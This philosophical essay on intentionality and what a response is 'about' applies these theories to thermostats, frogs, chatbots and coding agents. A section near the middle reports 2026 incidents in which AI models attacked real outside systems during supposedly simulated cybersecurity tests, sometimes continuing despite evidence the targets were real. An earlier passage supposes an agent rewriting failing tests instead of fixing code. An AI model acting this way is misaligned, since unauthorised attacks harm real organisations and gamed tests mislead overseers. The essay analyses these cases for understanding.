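The difference is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. This control can fail. If a machine that follows a moving light turns too far, it gets a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots in the other direction, and may swing more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed something similar in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more as it nears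 the mouth, and the water spills. Their comparison between animals and machines was more than a figure of speech, because it led them to suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

They also described purposeful movements that get no feedback once they have begun. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses probably have no time to correct the strike. A chatbot's single reply is rather like this, because the user's message sets its aim and nothing in the world corrects it along the way. A coding agent that runs its program after each change is more like the torpedo, because it gets feedback as it works.

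Some feedback also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that humans might differ from other mammals partly in their ability to make higher-order predictions.

They concluded that the same analysis of behaviour applies to organisms and machines, however complex, and that no difference in kind had yet appeared. They did mention abilities that only one group had, such as writing a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, which no machine could do then, though a language model can now draft one. They also expected learning and memory to be "quite rudimentary" in any robot that engineers could then build.

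### Taylor's objection

The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought these definitions were much too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, he pointed out that if behaviour is any change in an object relative to its surroundings, then an object that stands still while others move around it is behaving. He also complained that the 1943 essay never defined "correlation". In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and it is hard to think of a final condition that does not involve one. A clock runs on the energy in its spring, so its behaviour is active. If it runs down at ten past four, it has reached a definite relationship to that time of day, yet nobody thinks stopping then was its goal. Taylor suspected that people who pick out the goal of a lifeless process are tacitly relying on human purposes.

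Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor later that year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1950). As they remarked, he had objected to nearly everything in the original essay. They added that he had offered no account of purpose of his own, which they thought weakened his case. Taylor admitted the omission but denied that it weakened his criticisms. He was right, because a definition can be too broad whether or not its critic has a better one.

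Perry's 1917 article contains a stronger defence. Perry distinguished a system that merely tends to a certain state from one that tends to maintain it, and said that a system's actions prove the second if they regularly offset varying disturbances. A clock tends to run down, but if someone rewinds it, it does nothing to return to that state. A torpedo turns back towards the ship if a current pushes it off course. An experimenter can therefore find a system's goal by disturbing it in many ways and observing which condition it restores or approaches. For a torpedo that homes on sound, this is contact with the source of the sound. Its steering doesn't depend on the navy's goal of sinking ships.

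This answers much of Taylor's objection, but it leaves Holt with a problem, because the thermostat easily passes Perry's test. If the content of a mind is whatever the system's behaviour is a function of, then a thermostat has a temperature in mind, and most people will take this as evidence that the definition is too broad. Holt could accept the conclusion and say that the thermostat's mind is extremely small. Perry was more cautious, and thought that it would not be nonsense to call 20 degrees "good" for a thermostat that maintains it, but that it would be more useful to keep such words for something narrower.

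### Combining many responses

One way to narrow the definition comes from Holt himself, who held that behaviour begins only when reflexes are integrated. In his water-animal, for example, two reflexes together respond to something that neither responds to alone. Requiring integration would exclude a thermostat with one sensor and one switch.

We cannot exclude the torpedo, though, because Holt thought two reflexes were enough. When he gave the water-animal a third, which stops it from swimming into dangerously hot water, he said it already had two purposes. A torpedo that steers by sound and also keeps to a certain depth is just as integrated. Holt thought bees differed only in having several thousand such pathways. One could set the minimum somewhere between the torpedo and the bee, but Holt gave no reason for choosing one number over another.

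A language model combines very many features of a text to produce each word, so it is highly integrated in one sense. But Holt also expected integration to bring in more of the environment. His example was a child who plays with fire and has to learn to take the consequences into account. A coding agent can do something similar if it checks which other programs use a file before changing it. A chatbot can mention those programs but can't check them. By Holt's standard, then, the torpedo passes at a low level and the coding agent at a higher one, while the chatbot combines a lot of information without bringing in more of the environment.

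### Learning from results

Perry thought that the missing ingredient was learning. He summed up automatic adjustment in the formula

*E* + *R* = *C*

where *E* is what the environment does, *R* is the response and *C* is a constant result. Anyone who knows *E* and *C* can work out *R*. But this does not mean that the response happens *because* of the result. Suppose someone disconnects the radiators, so that burning fuel no longer warms the house. The thermostat will go on calling for heat whenever the room is cold. It reacts to the cold, and whether its reaction does any good makes no difference to whether it reacts in the same way next time.

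Perry argued that a result can explain a response only if the system responds that way when doing so leads to the result, and not otherwise. Learning makes this possible without any influence from the future. A rat that has got food by pressing a lever presses it again, and eventually gives up if the food stops coming. In an article announced for 1918, Perry called this capacity docility, in the old sense of being teachable, and he meant learning in the service of an end. Psychologists took up the idea. *Instinct and Purpose* observes that a simple slot machine is a poor model of a person because it never acquires new responses, as a child does when learning to play from sheet music. A review of Edward Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* reports that Tolman defined purpose by persistence and docility, and that experiments can show both even in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism.

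Ordinary thermostats and simple torpedoes fail this test. But some modern thermostats measure how long a house takes to warm up and turn on the heating earlier on cold mornings. Such a thermostat changes its response according to results, so if docility is all that purpose requires, it has a purpose, and thermostats are still the most awkward example for the definition.

Language models do most of their learning before anyone uses them. Training shapes a chatbot through successful predictions and, usually, good ratings from people, which may not be the results its users want. The model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but a chatbot can still use a correction while that correction remains in the text of the conversation. A coding agent can also drop a repair that fails and keep one that works, which fits Perry's description for as long as the task lasts. The agent then loses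 what it learned unless its software saves notes.

Requiring docility also excludes some animals that seem to act with a purpose. Perry accepted that if a bird inherits a fixed tendency to fly south in autumn, its migration is as automatic as a reflex. Learning may be essential to purpose, but it seems less essential to aboutness, since a bird that never learned anything might still have states that are about the position of the sun.

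### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offered a test that depends on the pattern of a creature's behaviour, not on how the creature came to behave that way. He was responding to Dennett, who is willing to call a thermostat a believer and imagines enriching one until the description becomes more apt. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its beliefs and desires when a chemical explanation would be deeper and more precise. He answers that beliefs and desires sometimes bring together cases that have nothing else in common, and he calls this the unity condition.

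Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is no need to say that the creature wants food or believes that food is near. A second animal responds to various smells, sounds and sights by running, swimming, climbing or killing. These cases share no single kind of stimulus or movement, but in each one the animal can do something to get food, and its movements tend to get it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that merely resemble ones in which food is available. Each episode still has its own chemical explanation, but no chemical explanation covers just this group. An observer who sees the cases as a group can predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow".

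Thermostats fail because a single link between one kind of input and one kind of output accounts for everything they do. The drinks machine in Dennett and Haugeland's Panama example does even worse, because it does nothing to get coins, whereas a thermostat at least acts to bring about a certain temperature. Bennett stresses that being artefacts does not disqualify them. A simple homing torpedo also fails, since "turn towards the louder side" fully describes its steering. A torpedo that could also search for a lost target, ignore decoys and follow a ship's wake would do better, because Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree.

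A chatbot does surprisingly well by this definition. People can ask for the capital of France in hundreds of ways and in many languages, and the answers may share no words except "Paris", or not even that in another script. These exchanges have in common that a person asks for France's capital and the chatbot names it. The network performs the same kind of calculation for every word, but that calculation also produces poems, recipes and mistakes, so it does not distinguish the answers about France from other output, just as chemistry does not distinguish an animal's search for food from its other behaviour. However, the pattern is one of questions and answers, and it extends to the world beyond the text only through the people who type and read.

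An experimenter can test whether a coding agent meets the condition by blocking its usual method. If the agent can't use a search tool, it may list the files and open them one by one. If a library is missing, the agent may install it or write the function itself. An agent that keeps finding new ways to make a program work is doing what Bennett's food-seeking animal does, and the most useful prediction is that it will get the program working somehow.

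Bennett adds that such predictions need a basis, or the pattern might be a coincidence. If an animal has always found food by running and climbing, we need a reason to expect it to dig. One possible reason is that evolution favoured ancestors whose various mechanisms got them food, and another is that the animal may have learned that digging works. Bennett sets aside "special creation", but says that one form of it would also provide a basis. That form could apply to machines. Engineers give agents a range of tools because those tools help to repair programs, and training adds further methods that have worked before.

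Bennett also uses the condition to decide *which* belief or desire to attribute. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or only want them to climb a tree. To tell which, an observer needs cases in which the companions could use the information for something other than climbing a tree. Similarly, a coding agent that works until all the tests pass may be aiming at a working program or only at passing tests. An experimenter could supply tests that a broken program would pass. If the agent stops once these pass, although it has seen evidence of the fault, or if it rewrites a failing test instead of fixing the program, passing tests is the better description of its goal.

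## Can a response be about what is absent, unreal or misdescribed?

The thermostat responds to a room, the torpedo to a ship and the coding agent to a file, all of which exist. But people often think about things that are not there. A woman may lie awake listening for a burglar when she is alone in the house and the noise is a branch tapping on the window. On Holt's account, she has in mind whatever her behaviour is a function of. Her behaviour is a function of the branch, since she would go back to sleep if someone cut it off, and it cannot be a function of a burglar who does not exist.

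This is Brentano's puzzle about missing objects again. Chisholm, in *Perceiving* (1957), notes that Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but needed a real tub to sit in. Responding to a burglar likewise seems to require a real burglar, whereas someone can fear a burglar who doesn't exist.

Things that are merely absent cause Holt less trouble. For past events, he could appeal to the traces they leave. Future events are harder. If the theatre has cancelled tonight's play, a man walking there has no performance to respond to. Holt could say that the man is responding to the advertisement he read that morning, but the man is thinking about the play. Holt's method of removing the candidates one at a time fails for unicorns, because there are no unicorns to remove.

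Some philosophers reply that there are non-existent objects. Colin McGinn, in *The Objects of Intentionality*, counts Zeus and Pegasus among the things people think about. This gives the thought an object, but Holt can't use it, because an experimenter can't move a non-existent object and see whether anyone's behaviour changes.

### Holt on hallucination

Holt knew about the problem in 1915, when he wrote that people who hallucinate adjust their bodies to the things they seem to see "as if they were there". He added that in some sense the things *are* there, just as in some sense there are objects in the space behind a mirror.

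Holt had worked out this comparison in an essay on illusion for the New Realists' joint volume, *The New Realism* by Holt, Marvin and colleagues (1912). Their opponents argued that what people see must be in their minds, since people often see what is not so. Holt answered by finding, for almost every such case, a physical device that does the same thing. Someone who presses on one eyeball sees double, and a stereoscopic camera also produces two images of a single object. People can see a star long after it has ceased to exist, and a photographic plate can record it just as late. A bowl of water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other, and in the same bowl a heated thermometer will fall while a chilled one rises. Nobody thinks that cameras and thermometers have private mental worlds, so distorted or delayed images are no evidence that people have them.

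This is a good argument, but in all these examples something outside the device produces the image. Holt admitted that hallucinations with no outside stimulus were harder to explain. He thought that colours and sounds were very rapid frequencies, which the nerves carry to the brain, and that the nervous system could sometimes generate the same frequencies by itself. The philosopher Arthur Lovejoy had objected that a hallucinated object would have to fill a space that everyone else could see was empty. Holt compared this space to the space in a mirror. He replied that reflected objects also appear in places that objects behind the mirror already occupy, and that nobody finds this troubling.

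He also distinguished being from reality. On his view, everything that anyone can perceive or think of has being, including a hallucinated snake, but it need not be real. He guessed that real things are those that belong to some very comprehensive system of related terms. He thought error consists of contradiction, for example between the propositions that there is a snake on the bed and that there isn't. He even claimed that nature is full of contradictions. For example, when two waves meet, the law of one may require a particle to go up and the law of the other may require it to go down. But these laws don't contradict each other, because each describes only what the particle would do if the other wave were absent.

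William Montague, another of the six New Realists, raised a more serious objection in the same volume. He agreed that unreal things have a kind of being, but he denied that they cause anything. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the straight stick produces the mistake, because water and air refract light differently. The bent stick has no effect on anyone's eyes. Montague also complained of finding no adequate account of what Holt meant by a "specific response". Holt replied that the world outside the mind is itself full of unrealities, and that they can enter consciousness without any distortion by the senses. He didn't explain how something with no effects could enter consciousness.

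Holt's 1915 definition answered Montague's complaint about specific response, but it strengthened the objection about causes. If behaviour has to depend on its object, then something that has no effects cannot be the object of behaviour. The mirror example does not help, because a reflected snake has an original in front of the glass and a hallucinated one does not. Holt could say that the hallucinated snake's shape and colours come from snakes the person saw earlier. But then the person would be responding to those snakes, and he does not think that they are on the bed.

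### What "as if" means

If the unreal snake does nothing, Holt's answer depends on the words "as if". On the simplest reading, the man's response is about a snake because he backs away from the bed as he would from a real snake. In the same sense, a thermostat behaves as if the room were warm when there is a lighted match under its metal strip. Such a comparison isn't mysterious, since it involves only what a body does and what it would do in other circumstances.

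But it is hard to say in what way the two responses must be similar. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, Chisholm (1952) considered the theory that a bell is a sign of food to a dog if it affects the dog as food would. If one shared effect is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, because they all cause some activity in the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat the bell. And if it must have effects that only food can have, only food can be a sign of food.

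The hallucinated snake raises the same difficulty. The man backs away as he would from a snake, but he might back away from a large spider or a fire in much the same way. Counting only the similarities that show he takes the thing to be a snake would assume what the comparison was meant to explain. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm extended the objection to definitions that use phrases such as "responses specific to dogs". Holt himself called the relation between a mind and its object "specific response".

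Perhaps "as if" means instead that the man's body is ready for a snake. Chisholm pointed out that "ready for", "set for" and "behave appropriately to" sound like descriptions of behaviour but already have the feature that needs explaining. For example, a household can be ready for a burglar who never comes. Chisholm also noted that people use "adjust to" in two ways, and Holt seems to move from one to the other. A man's legs can adjust to the pavement only if there is a pavement, but a hallucinating man's body can adjust to a snake that doesn't exist.

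Inventing a new term doesn't help either. A psychologist could avoid the word "expects" by saying the dog has a "food-expectancy". But Chisholm suspected that the psychologist could explain this term only by saying that the dog expects food.

### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm used these arguments to defend a version of Brentano's thesis. He held that we can describe everything merely physical without using sentences that behave like "Diogenes looked for an honest man". For example, we may say that a cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12, but we could say instead that if someone presses those two keys, it produces a slip marked "12". He argued that nobody had found a similar way to replace talk of belief. His article "Sentences about Believing", from 1955–56, criticised several attempts to define belief in terms of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*,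 the article helped make Brentano's ideas familiar to American philosophers.

In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tested the thesis on expectation, because he thought that expectation gave his opponents their best chance. The definition he considered can be put like this:

*S* expects *E* if *S*'s body is in a state that *E*, and only *E*, would fulfil, or that the absence of *E*, and only its absence, would disrupt.

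"Fulfil" might mean something like reinforcement, and "disrupt" something like shock or surprise. A physiologist might be able to measure both. Chisholm accepted that the definition might work for a dog that hears a dinner bell. The bell puts the dog in a state that food would reinforce or a lack of food would upset.

Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. If he never goes there, her absence won't surprise him, so we have to add the condition that he goes. But he may go only briefly, without caring much whether he sees her, and again feel no surprise. So we add that he looks for her, but "looks for" is the kind of term we were trying to avoid.

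Even if we allow it, the definition still fails. Jones may walk past his aunt and take her for someone else, or greet a stranger whom he takes for his aunt, so we have to add that he recognises her. He may meet her at the railway station while believing that he is at the bus terminal. He will then be surprised, although exactly what he expected has happened, so we have to add where he believes he is. He may also come across something he wants more than to find his aunt, and forget about her. The definition of expecting now mentions looking for, recognising, believing and wanting.

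The same thing happens with a coding agent that has just written that it will find this year's payroll file in a certain folder. A missing file will disrupt the agent's work only if the agent opens the folder, does not mistake last year's file for this year's, and is working on the computer it thinks it is.

More generally, what people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want, so no single kind of behaviour goes with a given belief. A woman who believes there is a burglar downstairs may hide, ring the police or go down with a poker. If she would rather have the insurance money than her jewellery, she may go back to sleep.

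The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite had tried to allow for desires. He suggested that someone believes a proposition if they would act in a way that tends to satisfy their desires when the proposition is true but not when it is false. Chisholm replied that some people who went over Niagara Falls wanted to survive and rightly believed that the water below was deep, yet acted in ways that did not tend to keep them alive. They presumably also held some false beliefs, perhaps about the strength of their barrels. Braithwaite's definition also mentions desires, so it would refute Brentano's thesis only if someone could define desires without mentioning beliefs.

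### Defining beliefs and desires together

Chisholm's argument is strong against attempts to define beliefs one at a time, but it does not rule out defining beliefs and desires together. The equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 each leave *x* undetermined, because each also contains *y*, but together they determine that *x* is 6 and *y* is 4. Similarly, a theory might describe how beliefs and desires combine to produce action, and how evidence changes beliefs, then define them all at once as the states that fit this description. Functionalists later developed this idea.

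Holt could not accept this reply without changing his theory, because a joint definition refers to several states that interact inside the organism.

Behaviour may also provide too little evidence to determine both what someone believes and what she cares about. If a woman stays in bed, she may believe that there is no burglar, or she may believe that there is one and not care. To find out which, an observer could tell her that her insurance has lapsed and watch what she does. But she may not believe the observer, so each new test requires further assumptions about her mind. This is a practical difficulty, and many tests together can reduce it.

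Chisholm did not claim to have proved that a definition was impossible. He thought someone might yet show how to build human beliefs out of the simple expectancies of animals and infants, but that there was some justification for accepting Brentano's thesis until they did.

### One object under two descriptions

Even if a response clearly depends on something real, it may be unclear how the responder represents that thing. In Chisholm's example, most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, but nobody knew that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, although Eisenhower was that man.

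Holt's relation does not distinguish between different descriptions of the same thing. If behaviour is a function of *a*, and *a* is the same thing as *b*, then behaviour is a function of *b*. Eisenhower was Truman's successor, so any soldier who responded to Eisenhower was responding to Truman's successor, and no experimenter could have removed one and left the other.

Holt would probably have answered that people respond to features of things. The soldier responded to Eisenhower's rank, which an experimenter could have changed, and not to a presidency that was still years away. This answer is an improvement because it explains how two people can respond to the same man and have different things in mind.

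However, one of Holt's examples shows that it is not enough. Holt describes someone who sits down in a public waiting room and notices "something I am sitting upon". Without moving, the person takes it to be a pocket-book, then a gold ring, a sticky piece of candy, an apple core and possibly a snake. Holt says the body takes up a new attitude with each guess, and that the person soon notices this if the guess is a snake.

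Suppose the object pressing on the person's leg is an apple core. The object and its pressure stay the same whether the person thinks of a ring or a snake. Only the person's readiness to act changes, so the difference between the two thoughts must lie there. Holt may be right that there is always such a difference. But the apple core has none of the features of a snake for the body to respond to. To explain why a certain tensing of the muscles is about a snake, Holt would have to say that it would be a suitable response to a snake, or that the body tenses as if a snake were there.

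### Real targets in a supposed simulation

In 2026, some AI models acted on real things that they described as something else. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which the company published that September, analyses the incidents in detail.

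Holt's method can identify what the models were responding to. The models sent commands to real systems, read the results and chose their next commands accordingly. If those systems had been different, the models would have acted differently. But identifying the systems does not show what the models took them to be.

Anthropic looked for an answer in the models' chains of thought, the text they write while working out what to do. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. When the model later found that the internet was real, it stopped its attack. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company shared its name with the fictional target.

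In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this claim and said it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had encountered considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.

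If the step would work whether the target was real or simulated, taking it is little evidence of what Mythos 5 believed. A model that thought it was in a simulation, and would have avoided harming anyone real, could take the same step as a model that knew the target was real and went ahead anyway. An observer faces the same problem with the woman who stays in bed.

Anthropic restarted the models from points within the recorded runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Perhaps it still treated the environment as a simulation, or perhaps its view of whether the environment was real made little difference to what it did. The first explanation has some support, because separate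 copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single results from the incident, without the earlier context, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system.

The results for Opus 4.7 are easier to interpret. It had already described the company as real, so Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead much less often. The clues changed whether the model treated the company as part of the exercise, although the company itself stayed the same. An observer who recorded only which company the model was responding to would have missed this change.

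## Which of its many causes is a response about, and when is it mistaken?

A frog flicks out its tongue at a passing fly. It will do the same if someone tosses a small dark pellet past it. The pellet causes this second response, yet it seems natural to say that the frog has made a mistake, because it took the pellet for food.

Holt has trouble saying this, because the frog's snapping is a function of small dark moving things, whether or not they are flies. The pellet is a small dark moving thing, so on his account the frog has made no mistake.

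### Too many candidates

A frog's snap at a fly depends on several things. The fly is food, it is small, dark and moving, it casts a pattern of light on the frog's retina, and the light makes nerve cells fire. The distance problem is to say which of these causes the response is about. Bode put a version of it to Holt, and the best reply was to look for whatever has to stay the same for the frog to snap. That rules out what happens in the frog's eye, but it identifies the object only as a small dark thing, not as food, because the frog still snaps if an experimenter swaps the fly for a pellet.

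The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a related difficulty about mistakes the disjunction problem. (A disjunction joins alternatives with "or".) Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a brain state that dogs normally cause but that a horse can also cause in poor light. The state might be about dogs, in which case the horse has produced an error, or it might be about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, in which case it is correct both times. A list of the state's causes gives us no reason to prefer either answer. If we can always add the cause of an apparent mistake to what the state is about, nothing is ever a mistake.

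### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske, another American philosopher, tried to explain content in terms of information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise the definition he gave in 1981. Under suitable background conditions, a state *r* carries the information that *p* if and only if

P(*p* | *r*) = 1

In other words, *p* is certain given that *r* has occurred.

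Suppose the frog's detector cells fire 100 times in a summer, and that flies cause 95 of these firings and pellets cause 5. If these proportions reflect the true probabilities, then

P(fly | firing) = 95/100 = 0.95

P(fly or pellet | firing) = 100/100 = 1

So the firing carries the information "fly or pellet", but not "fly". It also carries the information "small dark moving thing" and information about the light on the retina, because these too are present every time. The definition therefore solves neither problem. It also makes false information impossible, since a state can't carry the information that *p* unless *p* is true.

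Lowering the threshold to 0.9 would let the firing carry "fly" even when a pellet caused it, but Dretske wanted information to survive being passed on. If one signal makes a second 95% likely, and the second makes a fly 95% likely, the first may make a fly only about 90% likely (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). After enough steps, the probability could be very low.

Any threshold also ties content too closely to reliability. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. If a rabbit bolts 20 times and there is a fox only once, P(fox | alarm) is 0.05. Yet the alarm still seems to be about predators rather than rustling leaves.

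Dretske allowed for error in another way. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, he held that a state represents the information it carried when the subject finished learning to use it. Suppose a child learns to recognise robins until only a robin sets off the relevant state. If a painted finch sets it off a year later, the child is mistaken.

Fodor objected that a painted finch would also have set off the state during the lessons, if anyone had brought one. The lessons happened to include no painted finches and did not teach the child to tell them from robins, so it is unclear why the state should be about robins and not about robins-or-painted-finches.

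### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor proposed that mistakes depend on correct responses, but not the other way round. Similarly, shopkeepers accept forged banknotes only because they accept real ones, and they would still accept real ones if nobody forged any.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the theory with someone in whom both zebras and cleverly painted mules trigger the concept ZEBRA. We imagine breaking each connection in turn. If zebras no longer triggered the concept, painted mules would not either, because they trigger it only by looking like zebras. But zebras would still trigger it if painted mules stopped doing so, perhaps because the person had learned to spot the paint. The mule connection therefore depends on the zebra connection, but not the reverse, so the concept is about zebras and applying it to a mule is an error. Frequency does not matter, so this could be true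 even of someone who had met more painted mules than zebras.

A frog can't distinguish flies from pellets, and its response to each depends on its response to small dark moving things. Fodor accepted that the frog's state is therefore about small dark moving things. On his theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake, but it would be mistaken if an electrode in its brain triggered the snap.

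The theory's main weakness is that its result depends on how we imagine the connection breaking. If all zebras lost their stripes, they would stop triggering the concept, but painted mules would still trigger it, so the mule connection would not depend on the zebra connection. To get the right answer, Fodor has to consider changes in the thinker and keep the zebras as they are. Not every change in the thinker works either, since blindness would break both connections together. The relevant change seems to be one in which the thinker stops using the concept *for zebras*, but the theory was supposed to explain what it is for a concept to be for zebras.

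### What the detector is for

Another approach starts from function. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function, even if most hearts in the hospital have stopped. If the frog's detector has a function, it can fail too, and that failure might be the mistake we are looking for.

In 1986 Dretske applied this idea to bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north. The magnets line the bacteria up with the field, so they swim down, away from surface water, whose oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, they may swim up and die. One could say that the magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is, or that their function is only to show the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done correctly. Dretske thought that, in a creature this simple, function does not settle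 which description is right.

He suggested that a more complex creature might do better. If it could recognise a danger by several different signs, and learn new ones, no fixed list of signs would cover everything that might trigger its response. The signs would have only the danger itself in common.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan had already offered a more general solution, now known as teleosemantics, in 1984. She begins with a thing's "proper function", the effect that explains why things of its kind survived and multiplied. Hearts pump blood and make noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a proper function.

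She then distinguishes the part of a system that produces a signal from the part that uses it. In the frog, the eye and some of the brain produce the signal, and the tongue and gut use it. Finally, she asks what had to be true for using the signal to help the frog's ancestors in the normal way. They had to get food, so the signal means that there is food there, and it is false when a pellet sets it off. Similarly, the bacterium's magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet makes them misrepresent it.

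This deals with both problems. It rules out light on the retina and pellets as what the frog's response is about, because neither ever fed a frog. It also allows the rabbit's alarm to be about predators even though the alarm is usually false, because the few times it was true explain why rabbits still have it.

But evolutionary history can support more than one description of a function. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the philosopher Karen Neander took the corresponding state in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects, because evolution favoured toads in which such objects reliably produced it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in taking the frog's state to represent flies or nutritious objects, because frogs would not have kept snapping at small dark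 things if those things had not been nutritious. Both facts are part of the explanation. Neander's answer seems better for explaining how the eye works, and Shea's for explaining why frogs still snap. They disagree about whether the pellet produces a false signal, but both allow for false signals.

### Swampman

The American philosopher Donald Davidson published the best-known counterexample to historical theories in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and sits down to write philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything. As Landau and Keren explain, his internal states are organised just like an ordinary person's, but they have no content if content comes from a history of selection or learning.

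Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. Many people find this unbelievable, because Swampman can reach for a glass of water and drink from it. His success needs explaining as much as anyone else's, and the obvious explanation is that he can see where the glass is. He has a mind from the moment he exists under Holt's criterion, because it doesn't require any particular history.

Shea offers a compromise on which Swampman has no settled contents when he first appears, but can acquire them as he deals with his surroundings and learns from the results. According to Williams, Shea recognises three processes that can give a system's responses a standard of success: natural selection, contributing to the system's own survival, and learning from feedback. Swampman therefore lacks settled contents only for a short time, but that time still includes his first reach for the glass.

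When a developer copies a trained network's parameters to a second computer, the copy has the same ancestry as the original. A "swamp network" would instead get the same parameters by chance from a random number generator. It would give the same answers as the trained network, so no test of its answers could tell the two apart.

### Dogs, photographs and words

Suppose engineers train a network on labelled photographs of animals, and a certain pattern of activity in it occurs almost only when the photograph shows a dog. Later, a photograph of a horse in poor light produces the same pattern.

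Dretske's learning period gives a poor account of this case. Suppose the pattern occurred with 200 photographs at the end of training, and two of them showed foxes. The probability of a dog was then 0.99, not the 1 that Dretske requires, so the pattern never carried the information "dog". If the network instead made no errors on its training photographs, the pattern did carry "dog", but it equally carried "photograph that someone labelled 'dog'" and "one of these 200 photographs".

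Fodor's theory works better, because engineers can break the connections instead of only imagining it. They could retrain one copy of the network so that dogs no longer produce the pattern, and another so that dark horses no longer do. The dependence would be asymmetric if dark horses also stopped producing the pattern in the first copy, but dogs still produced it in the second. As with the zebras, though, the result may depend on how the engineers retrain the network.

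A language model that receives only text presents a further difficulty, because dogs affect it only through what people write about them. If the word "dog" stopped producing a certain state in the model, people's sentences about their dogs would stop producing it too. But if English speakers began to use "dog" for cats, the word would still produce the state. The state's connection with dogs therefore depends on its connection with the word, but not vice versa, so Fodor's theory seems to imply that the state is about the word.

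This argument is weaker if many different words lead to the same state. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features became active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. If the state would still occur after any one word was removed, it is not about that word. People use "dog", "chien" and "the animal that barks" to refer to dogs, and this shared use is a reason to think the state is about dogs, although someone could still say it is about a large family of words.

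Comparing networks with each other does not show what their responses are about. Landau and Keren criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large networks come to resemble one another because they are approximating a single reality. The evidence for it came from measuring whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. But two networks could agree perfectly and both be tracking dogs-or-dark-horses. Landau and Keren also cite later work which found that larger networks are more likely to resemble each other by chance. When the researchers corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more modest ones remained.

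### Is training a kind of selection?

Millikan's theory applies to networks only if training can give their states functions. Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent. The network produces an output, and a formula measures the error, or loss, *L*. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter *w* according to the rule

new *w* = *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and *η* is a small positive number that controls the size of the step. If increasing a parameter would increase the error, the rule lowers it slightly. The algorithm repeats this a vast number of times.

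Unlike natural selection, training usually involves only one network rather than a population that reproduces, and the changes are not random, because the algorithm calculates which direction will reduce the error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the lack of randomness does not matter, because both processes create a standard of normal and abnormal performance. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also accepts that training is a form of selection, and that it can give a model's internal states functions, so that they can be correct or incorrect.

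They seem to be right. A historical theory requires that a state exist because of what states like it did. Breeding and learning can both meet this requirement. If the absence of random mutation were an objection, it would also apply to much human learning.

Some states in a trained network will be by-products with no function, like the noise of the heart. A pattern may vary with the weather in a photograph without ever having helped to reduce the network's error. To show that a pattern has a function, researchers need evidence that it affected the network's output during training, and that training kept it because of that effect.

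Functions may also be too easy to acquire. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a blog post about the vector grounding problem, pointed out that engineers also tune ordinary automatic controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. A teleosemanticist can accept that a temperature controller of this kind represents temperature and sometimes misrepresents it. But then a system can have states that can be mistaken without having anything close to a mind.

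### The vector grounding argument

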